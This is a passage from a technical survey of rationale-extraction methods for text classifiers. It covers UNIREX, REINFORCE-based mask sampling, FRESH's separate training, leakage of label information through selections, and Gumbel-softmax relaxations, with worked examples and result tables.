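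Hsia and colleagues built their wrapper deliberately, and a classifier trained with UNIREX's losses need not learn to behave like it. UNIREX's scores suggest that its classifier learns little of that behaviour. The difference between the measures can be at most 1. The wrapper reached 0.74 to 0.82 on film reviews, whereas UNIREX reached 0.15 on SST with separate models and 0.19 with a shared encoder. The datasets and rationale lengths differ, but the gap is large. A classifier can also lower the losses legitimately. If the extractor picks the words that express an opinion, the classifier *should* be unsure about what remains. The losses don't favour this over the wrapper's behaviour, because both lead to the same scores.

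An ablation by Chan and colleagues suggests that the learning is narrow. They trained the shared-encoder version on SST with only one of the two faithfulness losses. With the comprehensiveness loss alone, comprehensiveness rose to 0.350, the best in the paper for this dataset, but sufficiency was 0.310, nearly as bad as with random rationales. With the sufficiency loss alone, sufficiency was 0.152, but comprehensiveness was 0.166, about the level of random rationales. They conclude that the losses complement each other, and using both did give the best sufficiency of all, 0.113. The results could also mean that each measure improves little unless it is a training target. The measures test different things, so one can improve without the other even if the learning isn't narrow. But if training had made the classifier rely on the rationale in general, one would expect more of the benefit to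 carry over from one measure to the other.

### Inputs that don't look like text

Masked inputs distort the measures even when the measures play no part in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that an ordinary classifier is never trained on texts with most of their words missing, so it has not learned what to predict for them. Its predictions there depend heavily on things that nobody wants an explanation to reflect, such as the network's random starting values. In their example, a classifier is trained on single words. Masking the only word leaves a bare mask symbol, so every explanation involves the prediction for a symbol that never occurred in training.

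Their remedy is to add a randomly masked copy of every training text that keeps the label and between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets but raised it by up to 22.9 points on masked inputs. Many explanations also scored worse. For the best of a set of randomly drawn rationales, comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 0.56 to 0.32, and sufficiency on SNLI, an inference dataset, worsened from −0.02 to 0.15. Hase and colleagues explain that the measures are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, where some subset of words that sends the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 is easier to find.

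UNIREX also trains on masked inputs, so its classifier has seen such texts. Hase and colleagues mask words at random and keep the true label, so the classifier learns to predict from the remaining words, and the fact that words are missing gives no information about the target. UNIREX instead masks according to its own extractor and trains the classifier towards the true label on one part of the text and away from it on the other, so it helps the classifier to recognise which part it has been given. After this training, the random starting values matter less, but the developers have trained in the response to masked text, so a good score partly confirms that the training worked.

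Hase and colleagues consider it safe to optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency once a classifier has trained on random masks. Unlike UNIREX, they leave the classifier fixed and search for better rationales. Their best method starts from random masks, tries small changes and keeps those that improve the score. It needs no gradient, so hard selection is no obstacle, but it needs about 1,000 passes through the classifier for each explanation, compared with one for UNIREX.

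### Transfer to unseen tasks

The best evidence that what UNIREX's classifiers learn is not specific to one dataset comes from a transfer test. Chan and colleagues trained on SST and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without further training, on two other review datasets and on three unrelated tasks, which were detecting hate speech, offensive language and irony. The separate models with the faithfulness loss kept comprehensiveness above sufficiency on all five. On Yelp reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.265 and sufficiency 0.097, compared with 0.138 and 0.143 without the faithfulness loss. On hate speech, the scores were 0.167 and 0.115, compared with 0.122 and 0.246. The classifier detected hate speech poorly, with an F1 score of about 10 out of 100, but neither measure requires correct predictions. Chan and colleagues conclude that the match between classifier and extractor does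 not depend on the dataset or the task.

That match does seem to carry over to new texts, so the classifier can't merely have memorised how to treat the SST sentences. But the result doesn't show what the classifier learned, because relying on opinion words and recognising bare strings of them as rationales would both work on new texts. The classifier trained towards random rationales serves as a control. On hate speech its comprehensiveness was 0.150, close to the separate models' 0.167 and well within the spread of ±0.084, although its rationales were chosen without looking at the text. Its sufficiency was 0.297, far worse than 0.115. So in this test, too, the case for UNIREX rests on sufficiency, since a classifier can't do well on that measure with arbitrary words.

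## Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola: sampling the mask and rewarding good samples

UNIREX leaves the extractor without a gradient from the prediction loss. An older approach gets one by choosing the tokens at random. The extractor sets the probability of keeping each token, and a random draw decides which tokens are kept. The loss still jumps from one mask to the next, but the average loss over all possible draws changes smoothly with the probabilities. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) used this in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* to train an extractor and a predictor together without gold rationales. Their gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy.

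### An extractor that outputs probabilities

The system is a select-predict pipeline. A recurrent network processes the text in both directions and gives each token a real number $s_t$, called its logit. The logistic function turns the logit into an inclusion probability $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-s_t})$, and a random draw sets $m_t$ to 1 with that probability and to 0 otherwise.

In the simpler version, the draws are independent given the text, so the probability of a mask is the product of the probabilities of its entries. In the recurrent version, the extractor samples entries from left to right and each probability also depends on the earlier choices, so it can learn to select phrases or avoid picking the same word twice.

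Each mask has a cost, made up of the prediction error and two penalties:

$$c(m) = \lVert \hat y(m) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

Here $\hat y(m)$ is the prediction from the kept tokens and $y$ is the true rating. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises each kept token, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours runs of consecutive words. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ for their main test. With that setting, the rationale "plot truly" from "the plot is truly dull" has a penalty of $10\lambda_1$ (two words and four switches), while "truly dull" has a penalty of $4\lambda_1$ (two words and one switch).

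This system penalizes length instead of setting a top-k budget, so a word is worth keeping only if it lowers the prediction error by more than it adds in penalties. Rationale length can therefore vary between reviews, which makes sense if some say more about the matter than others. But the developer can't directly set the length to 10 per cent of the tokens, and has to try several values of $\lambda_1$ until the average length is right.

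### Why the average loss has a gradient

Take "the plot is truly dull" again, keep "plot", leave out "the", "is" and "truly", and let only "dull" be random, with inclusion probability $p$. Ignoring the penalties, suppose that the loss is 0.2 with "dull" and 1.2 without it. The average loss is then

$$0.2\,p + 1.2\,(1-p) = 1.2 - p.$$

The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the logit of "dull" is $-p(1-p)$, or −0.25 at $p = 0.5$. The two losses are constants, as they were under hard selection, so the gradient comes from the probabilities that weight them. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such a random on-off unit is equivalent to adding noise to a score and comparing the result with a fixed threshold. Sampling the mask is therefore the same kind of smoothing as adding a random number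 to the score of "dull".

For a whole text, the average covers every possible mask, each weighted by its probability $p(m)$. A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ masks, so a 145-word review has more than $10^{43}$. That is too many terms to sum, so the gradient has to be estimated from a few sampled masks.

### The REINFORCE estimator

To estimate the gradient from samples, Lei and colleagues rewrite it as an average over masks. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla p(m) = p(m)\,\nabla \log p(m)$, and therefore

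$$\nabla_\phi \,\mathbb{E}[c(m)] = \sum_m c(m)\,\nabla_\phi\, p(m) = \sum_m p(m)\, c(m)\,\nabla_\phi \log p(m) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(m)\,\nabla_\phi \log p(m)\big].$$

The system draws a mask, runs the predictor on the kept tokens, and estimates the gradient by multiplying the cost by the gradient of the mask's log-probability. Williams named this family of algorithms REINFORCE. The estimate is unbiased because its expected value, the right-hand side of the equation, equals the gradient of the average cost.

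If the mask entries are drawn independently, the derivative of the mask's log-probability with respect to the logit for token $t$ is $m_t - p_t$, and backpropagation carries it into the extractor's parameters. The predictor's parameters get the usual gradient of the cost function, averaged over the sampled masks.

The derivation needs probabilities that change smoothly with the parameters. Under hard top-k, the chosen mask has a fixed probability of 1, so $\nabla \log p(m)$ is zero and the trick provides no training signal. The logistic function avoids this because it never reaches 0 or 1.

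The estimator uses only the numerical value of the cost. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the estimator therefore works with any cost that one can compute, including the output of a black box. But it ignores the useful information in the derivatives of the loss with respect to the mask entries, such as the −0.6 for "dull" in the first example.

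### One step with "dull"

At $p = 0.5$, the draw keeps or drops "dull" with equal probability.

| Draw | Loss | $m - p$ | Estimate | Estimate with a baseline of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dull" kept | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.25 |
| "dull" dropped | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.25 |

The two estimates have opposite signs. Gradient descent moves against the estimate, so after the good draw it lowers the logit of "dull". Both losses are positive, so each update makes the sampled choice less likely. The logit rises on average only because the update after the bad draw is six times as large. The mean of the two estimates, −0.25, equals the exact gradient, but their standard deviation is 0.35.

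Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the loss fixes this. With $b = 0.7$, the good draw counts as 0.5 better than expected and the bad one as 0.5 worse, and both estimates become −0.25. A baseline adds no bias as long as it does not depend on the draw, because $m - p$ is zero on average and so is any constant multiple of it. Williams suggests a running average of past rewards, but says his analysis gives no grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

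The best constant is not always the average loss. *Collective is different* (2025), a paper on self-organised patterning that needs the same estimator, derives the value that minimises the variance:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert S\rVert^2\big]}, \qquad S = \nabla \log p(m).$$

At $p = 0.5$, $S^2$ is 0.25 for both draws, so $b^*$ equals the mean loss, 0.7. At $p = 0.9$, the mean loss is 0.3 but $b^*$ is 1.1. A baseline of 1.1 makes both gradient estimates −0.09, which is the exact gradient. Using the mean loss as the baseline gives estimates of −0.01 and −0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.24, not much better than the 0.33 without a baseline. Computing $b^*$ requires the loss both with and without the word, and those two losses are enough to compute the gradient directly.

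### Many tokens, one loss

The right baseline removes all the noise from the gradient estimate when only one word's selection is random, but it can't when many are. Every token's estimate contains the same loss, which also depends on the draws for all the other tokens. The predictor returns one number for the whole mask, which doesn't identify the word responsible.

Suppose the text also has 100 minor words, each kept with probability 0.5. When kept, half of them raise the loss by 0.02 and half lower it by 0.02. The average loss is still 0.7. With that as the baseline, the estimate for "dull" still averages −0.25, now with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is tolerable. But for each minor word, the true derivative is only 0.005 in size, while its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.25, nearly all of it due to whether "dull" was in the sample. It takes about 2,600 draws to bring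 the standard error down to the size of the derivative.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives the variance of the plain estimator as order $D^2$ when the cost is a sum of $D$ terms. A baseline can remove the part due to the average cost, but if the terms vary independently, the rest still grows in proportion to $D$.

The noise matters in practice. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to place boundaries in a string of bytes, which also requires a long series of yes-or-no choices. With one sample per sequence, plain REINFORCE was too noisy to learn efficiently, so the system subtracts a baseline that estimates how hard the next byte is to predict regardless of the boundaries. Lei and colleagues derived their estimator without a baseline and mentioned variance reduction only as an optional addition for stability.

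### The beer reviews

Lei and colleagues evaluated the system on about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste, and give it an overall score. These ratings were the only supervision. The test set was 994 reviews in which annotators had labelled every sentence with the aspects it describes.

The aspect ratings are correlated with one another, at 63.5 per cent on average, so a predictor could estimate the rating for smell from a sentence about taste. The rationale would then be about the wrong aspect. Lei and colleagues therefore predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and picked the reviews where this prediction was least accurate. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because its rating remained too closely correlated with the overall score.

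Precision is the share of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. One baseline was a support vector machine, a linear classifier using single words and word pairs, which selects its highest-weighted features. The other was a recurrent network with attention, which selects the words with the highest attention weights. All methods kept about the same share of the text, 13 or 14 per cent for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate.

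| Method | Appearance, % precision | Smell, % precision | Palate, % precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Sampled mask, independent | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Sampled mask, recurrent | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

This was a strong result for 2016, and it shows that an extractor can learn what to select from ratings alone. Precision was low in the first epochs and rose only after some exploration. It rose faster for the recurrent version, but both versions ended with similar precision. In a separate run that predicted all the aspects, the error was close to that of a predictor given the full text, even when the extractor kept few words.

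The measure is lenient, though. About ten words make up 7 per cent of an average review, and they score 100 per cent if they all come from one sentence about smell, even if half of them are words like "the". The switching penalty favours adjacent words, which helps to keep the selection inside one sentence, whereas the attention baseline picks words one by one. Part of the lead over attention may come from this penalty, and the table has no run without it. The table also doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The paper on FRESH, a later system that trains its two models separately, reports that results varied widely when Lei et al.'s method was trained with different random seeds.

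A second test, on questions from the forum AskUbuntu, gave less clear results. The extractor had to shorten a question so that a retrieval model could still find similar ones. On the test set, retrieval reached a mean average precision of 53.0 using the full question body, 55.6 using the best rationales, which kept a third of the words, and 60.0 using the question's title. Lei and colleagues describe the rationales as performing close to the titles, which is true on the development set, where both reached 56.5.

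### Policy gradients in 2025 and 2026

Later extractors of this design mostly kept the random mask but replaced the gradient estimator. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) reused the system with the Gumbel trick, which lets gradients pass through the sampling step, for "fast and stable convergence". *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes Gumbel-softmax sampling as the normal practice. REINFORCE and related estimators, called policy gradients when they train a system to make choices, are still useful when the predictor is a large language model that provides no gradient.

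*Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiLight, the recent system most similar to the 2016 one. HiLight keeps the independent draw for each token but changes most other parts of the system. The extractor is a pretrained language model with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predictor is a frozen language model with 14 billion parameters that reads the whole text, with tags around the selected passages. The reward is the predictor's score on the task.

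For each text, the system draws four masks, subtracts their average reward from each mask's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards. The average is a baseline specific to the text, so a mask gets no credit just because the question was easy. If all four masks earn the same reward, the extractor gets no policy gradient from them. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each group by its own random spread, so the gradient estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

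HiLight also has a fixed budget of 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens. If a draw selects too many, HiLight keeps only those with the highest probabilities. This cut is a hard top-k and passes no gradient, but training still works because the sampling happens before the cut and the estimator uses the log-probability of the original draw. The loss has two further terms. The first keeps the average inclusion probability near the budget, and the second rewards uncertain probabilities. The second matters because the derivative for a token contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so an extractor that becomes certain too early nearly stops learning. On product recommendation, dropping either term lowered the hit rate from 0.0287 to about 0.027.

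On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several passages, highlighting raised the F1 score from 0.706 to 0.741, while random highlights lowered it to 0.635. When the predictor saw only the selected passages, as in a select-predict pipeline, the score was 0.658. Keeping the full text avoids that loss but no longer guarantees that the predictor uses only the selected words. However, a frozen predictor can't adapt to odd selections as one trained jointly with its extractor can. The highlights also raised the recommendation hit rates of five other language models by 9 to 19 per cent, so they are useful to models other than the predictor used in training.

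Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use no mask. Their language model reasons about the retrieved passages and then writes out the evidence, and its reward combines answer correctness, length and format. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences, turning rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 into −1 and +1, so they set a minimum for the divisor. With the smaller of their models, the evidence was about one thirty-eighth as long as the passages and gave an F1 score of 70.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 70.1 for the full passages. However, a model that writes out its evidence can misquote the passages, which a mask over the original tokens prevents.

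*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) deals with the shared loss itself. Its model edits a store of evidence by adding, dropping and linking items. Each action has its own reward, which goes only to the tokens that produced it. The system also compares rewards only between actions of the same type, so a good deletion no longer loses credit because of a bad addition elsewhere in the same attempt.

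## FRESH: training extractor and predictor separately

Lei and colleagues' extractor learns from the predictor's loss, but only through a very noisy gradient estimate. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) removed this link in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. Their system, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency Thresholding), trains its models one after another, each with an ordinary loss, so no gradient has to pass through the selection step. This made training much more reliable. Jain and colleagues call the rationales faithful by construction because the predictor sees nothing else. That is true of the predictor, but another model has already read the whole text to choose the words.

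### Three stages

FRESH first trains a classifier, called the support model, on full texts and uses it only to score tokens. Jain and colleagues built it on BERT, a pretrained Transformer, and tried two kinds of score. The attention score is the weight that each token receives, in the second-to-last layer, from a special marker at the start of the text. The gradient score measures how much a small change in the token's embedding changes the output. This gradient is not zero, because the support model reads the whole text without a selection step.

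Next, a fixed rule turns the scores into a mask by keeping either the top k tokens or the run of k consecutive tokens with the highest total score. Where human rationales exist, k is their average length, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent of the text; otherwise it is 20 per cent of the text. An optional extractor then learns to reproduce this mask, as if annotators had marked the selected tokens.

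Finally, a new classifier, the predictor, trains on the selected words alone. The mask stays fixed while the later models train, so their gradients never include the factor $\partial m/\partial s$.

The drawback is that training the predictor doesn't correct a bad selection. Suppose the support model gives its highest scores to "plot" and "truly" in "the plot is truly dull". The predictor then trains on "plot truly" with a loss of 1.2, but that loss doesn't update the models that left out "dull".

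Training the optional extractor on the masks did not improve results, so the simplest version of FRESH has no learned extractor. A learned extractor is useful if some human rationales are available to add to the masks. Adding them improved results slightly on Evidence Inference, a set of clinical-trial abstracts, but not on MultiRC.

### FRESH against the end-to-end systems

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with the REINFORCE system of Lei and colleagues and with HardKuma, which softens the on-off choice for each token so that gradients can pass through. The figures are macro F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) for top-k rationales, with the lowest and highest scores across random seeds in brackets. AGNews is a set of news articles on four topics.

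| System | SST (20% of text) | AGNews (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movies (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) |
| FRESH, attention | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |
| FRESH, gradients | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |
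| REINFORCE | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |
| HardKuma | 0.59 (0.58–0.61) | 0.72 (0.19–0.80) | 0.50 (0.38–0.60) | – | 0.44 (0.30–0.55) |

On Movies, FRESH with attention scores comes within a point of a model given the full text. It loses nine points on SST, but sentences there average 17 tokens, so the predictor receives only three or four.

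The REINFORCE system's range on SST explains much of its lower average. Its lowest score, 0.47, is no better than guessing between two classes. If only one of the five runs was that bad, the other four averaged 0.81, the same as FRESH. So on SST, the main benefit of separate training was avoiding failed runs. The REINFORCE system's best run scored 0.84, higher than every FRESH run, which may hint at how much the missing feedback lowers FRESH's score. But that run came after Jain and colleagues had tried 20 settings of the system's two penalty weights, a search FRESH didn't need.

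HardKuma's 0.72 on AGNews can't be a mean over five seeds, because one run at 0.19 and four at 0.80 would average only 0.68. The figure may be a median or a misprint, but the range shows that at least one run failed.

One weakness of FRESH is that the best score varies by dataset. Attention beats gradients by 13 points on SST but loses by three on MultiRC. A developer therefore has to try each score and compare the trained predictors, whereas an extractor trained on the predictor's loss could in principle learn which words help.

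### How fair was the comparison?

The end-to-end systems were at a disadvantage against FRESH. Both tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the systems' rationales to length k at test time. A predictor trained on nearly complete texts then had to classify a fifth of each one, which is the problem of unfamiliar inputs that Hase and colleagues described. FRESH's predictor was trained on rationales of the same length as those used at test time.

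Jain and colleagues also rebuilt both systems on BERT and trained only its top two layers. They point out that methods like HardKuma tend to set token embeddings to zero, which may harm a Transformer whose lower layers stay fixed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) collects published figures for SST, in which HardKuma's error was only 3 per cent higher than that of a full-text model with an equivalent architecture, compared with 23 per cent for REINFORCE and 90 per cent for FRESH. These figures suggest that HardKuma's 0.59 in the table has more to do with the rebuilt version than with the method, though they don't show that HardKuma is better than the other systems, because the architectures differ.

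### People in the predictor's place

Jain and colleagues asked crowd workers to classify texts from the rationale alone. Three workers judged each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC items. When FRESH supplied the rationale as consecutive words, workers chose the right label for 92 per cent of the reviews, compared with 88 per cent for the REINFORCE system and 84 per cent for a random passage of the same length. On MultiRC the figures were 69, 57 and 65 per cent. With gold rationales, workers were right on 99 per cent of the reviews and 87 per cent of the MultiRC items.

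With 100 texts, most of these figures have a standard error of three to five points, so FRESH's lead over a random passage is uncertain. A passage almost a third as long as a long film review usually reveals the verdict, whichever part of the review it comes from. On MultiRC, the workers found consecutive words easier to read than scattered ones, rating them 3.68 versus 2.50 on a five-point scale. The difference was small on film reviews (3.88 versus 3.63).

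### What the construction guarantees

FRESH guarantees that only words in the rationale contributed to the predictor's output. This would hold even for randomly chosen words, so it doesn't depend on whether the scores explain the support model. Jain and colleagues could therefore use attention weights, whose value as explanations is disputed. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't readily explain why the support model gave these words high scores, or how the predictor uses them to choose a class.

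The unexplained choice of words can itself carry information about the label. Suppose "truly" occurs in 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, so its presence in a review doesn't help predict the label, but the support model's scores put it in the rationale for 450 of the negative reviews and only 50 of the positive ones. A predictor trained on these rationales can learn to answer "negative" whenever it sees "truly", and it will be right for 90 per cent of the rationales that contain the word. The predictor uses only the word it received, as guaranteed, but the information came from the rest of the review.

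Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this idea into a definition. Let $x_v$ be the words at a set of positions $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the extractor selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes the label if, for some rationales that occur with positive probability,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\ E_v = 1) \;\neq\; P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

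In the example, the left side is 0.9 for "negative" and the right side is 0.5. If the two sides are equal for all rationales, a reader who sees the words has everything the predictor could learn from them.

In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), Zheng, Booth and colleagues described an extreme case with stages much like FRESH's. An ordinary classifier reads the full text. A selector then picks the first word if the classifier's prediction is positive, and the first two words if it is negative. A new classifier trains to recover the prediction from these words, and it can match the original classifier's accuracy with a rationale that explains nothing. FRESH couldn't encode the prediction in the rationale's length, because its rationales take up a fixed share of the text. But they also considered a selector that picks the three most positive or the three most negative words,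 depending on the first classifier's prediction. Those rationales fit a fixed budget and look sensible, although the classifier still made its decision before the selector chose the words.

### Does separate training prevent hidden codes?

When extractor and predictor train together, they can lower their shared loss by developing a code, in which the selection itself signals the label. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained L2X, a jointly trained system, to select a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit. Its predictor named the digit with 96 per cent accuracy, which the brightness of one pixel would not allow, so the pixel's position gave the answer. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the same danger for jointly trained text systems, even when the original dataset has no misleading correlations. FRESH removes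 the incentive by training extractor and predictor separately, so its support model gets no reward for scores that help the predictor in this way.

FRESH's predictor trains on the support model's selections and can pick up any regularity in them, whether or not training put it there. Holvoet (2025) therefore goes too far in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* by claiming that a system can learn hidden codes *only* if its two models train jointly. According to *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), the masks that popular attribution methods produce on real data leak a significant amount of information about the class, which distorts evaluations based on masked inputs. Jethani and colleagues warn that a classifier retrained on masked inputs, as in FRESH's last stage, can learn to use such codes.

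Jacovi and Goldberg tested FRESH itself. They trained a small network to guess each system's prediction from the mask alone, without any words. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Random guess | REINFORCE | HardKuma | FRESH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
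| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (newsgroup posts) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

On the first four datasets, FRESH's masks reveal less about the label than those of the jointly trained systems, which fits the argument about incentives. On SST they reveal almost nothing. The higher figure on Evidence Inference is weak evidence of a leak, since 39 per cent of the test abstracts belong to the largest class and a network that always predicted that class would probably do about as well. Some of the accuracy on AGNews may come from the length of the text, which a mask reveals because it has one entry per token.

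Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to guess the predictions from the rationale's length and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For FRESH, these guesses scored one to four points higher than guesses based on the same features of the full text. They note that neither test proves that the predictor uses such signals, only that nothing rules it out.

### Sensible words, chosen for hidden reasons

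Neither test can detect a hidden decision behind ordinary words. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it's so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because "Iran" is correlated with bad reviews in its training data, but it passes on "disappointed". The predictor also outputs "negative", and the reader sees what looks like an innocent mistake. Something similar could happen in FRESH. Jain and colleagues point out that a Transformer's vector at one word's position may contain information from any other word, so a high attention score for "disappointed" may partly reflect "Iran".

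Puli and colleagues found a mild form of this in Llama 3, which had not been trained with any predictor. They gave it reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Some of the reviews then told the reader to swap the adjectives. The model had to judge the film and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases it selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The selected adjective is a real reason for the judgement, but a reader can't tell why it counted and the other didn't.

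Detecting such cases requires a second model. EVAL-X, a test by Jethani and colleagues, trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs, as Hase and colleagues do with their classifiers. Because the masks are random, the evaluator has no code to learn. Shown "truly" from the example above, it should give "negative" a probability of 0.5, while the predictor gives it 0.9. Holvoet measures unfaithfulness with the same comparison, taking the gap in accuracy between a system's own predictor and one trained separately.

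This catches arbitrary codes but not well-disguised ones. Hsia and colleagues built ten-word rationales for film reviews, knowing nothing about the classifier except its predicted labels. The evaluator still reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on them, high enough to pass. Puli and colleagues proved that a rationale with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode the label. When the budget is too small to reach that score, however, an encoding rationale can outrank a non-encoding one. They subtract a penalty for the mutual information between $E_v$ and the label given the selected words, which measures how much the choice of words reveals about the label beyond the words themselves. With a large enough penalty, every encoding rationale scores below every non-encoding one, provided that the models used for the estimates are accurate.

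### Should the decision come first?

Jain and colleagues want faithful explanations partly because they can help detect when a model uses sensitive features such as gender. Suppose FRESH screens job applications and "she" never appears in a rationale. The predictor has not used the word, but the support model received it as input and may have selected an applicant's career break because of it. FRESH's guarantee covers only how the predictor uses the rationale, not how the support model chooses it.

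Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The classifier decides on the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the decision, and the system checks that the same classifier reaches the same decision from those words alone. No hidden decision comes before the classifier's, and accuracy doesn't fall. The rationale is no longer meant to contain everything that mattered, only enough evidence to support the decision. Because the check runs the classifier on fragments, Jacovi and Goldberg also train it on randomly highlighted texts.

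Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction but insist that people must be able to understand the selector. Their experiments suggest that current selectors are far from meeting this requirement. They replaced single words in SST sentences with close synonyms. When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 23 per cent of cases with the REINFORCE system and 34 per cent with HardKuma, often at words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. Zheng and colleagues did not run these tests on FRESH, but its selector is also a network that reads the whole sentence.

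## HardKuma and Gumbel-softmax: a soft on-off choice for each token

FRESH trains its models one after another, so it doesn't need a gradient through the selection. Other researchers trained the extractor and predictor together and made the selection soft. Each token gets a random weight between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the token's score, so ordinary backpropagation can train the extractor. The gradient is usually far less noisy than the one Lei and colleagues used. However, the predictor trains on partly visible words, and what it learns may not hold once every word is either present or absent.

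### Drawing the noise first

In Lei and colleagues' system, the extractor sets a probability $p$, and a random draw then produces a 0 or a 1. Backpropagation stops at the draw. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, explain a way round this called reparameterisation. A reparameterised system first draws noise from a fixed distribution, then computes the sample from the noise and the parameters. For example, to sample from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it draws $z$ from the standard normal distribution and computes $\mu + \sigma z$. The noise doesn't depend on the parameters, so for any given $z$ the sample has ordinary derivatives, 1 with respect to $\mu$ and $z$ with respect to $\sigma$.

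An on-off choice can take the same form. Let $s$ be the token's logit and $u$ a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The rule

$$m = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s + \varepsilon > 0, \ \text{ otherwise } \ 0, \qquad \varepsilon = \ln u - \ln(1-u)$$

keeps the token with exactly the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. This alone doesn't help, because the last step is still a comparison and its derivative is zero. The relaxation replaces the comparison with the logistic function, written $\operatorname{sig}$, and a temperature $\tau$:

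$$\tilde m = \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{s + \varepsilon}{\tau}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial s} = \frac{\tilde m\,(1 - \tilde m)}{\tau}.$$

The derivative is positive for every draw. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) independently developed the same relaxation in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. The "Gumbel" in their name for it refers to the noise $\varepsilon$, which is the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution. At any temperature, the soft mask is above 0.5 with probability $p$, so rounding it gives back the original random choice.

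Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, use this relaxation to select sentences, and print it as

$$m_j^* = \operatorname{sig}\!\left(\frac{\log p(m_j \mid x) + g_j}{\tau}\right),$$

where $g_j$ is a single Gumbel draw. Taken literally, this formula doesn't keep a sentence with the intended probability. The value exceeds 0.5 with probability $1 - e^{-p}$, which is 39 per cent for $p = 0.5$ and only 63 per cent for $p = 1$. It may be shorthand for the version with two draws, which Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, write out for a similar extractor. The temperature works the same way in both.

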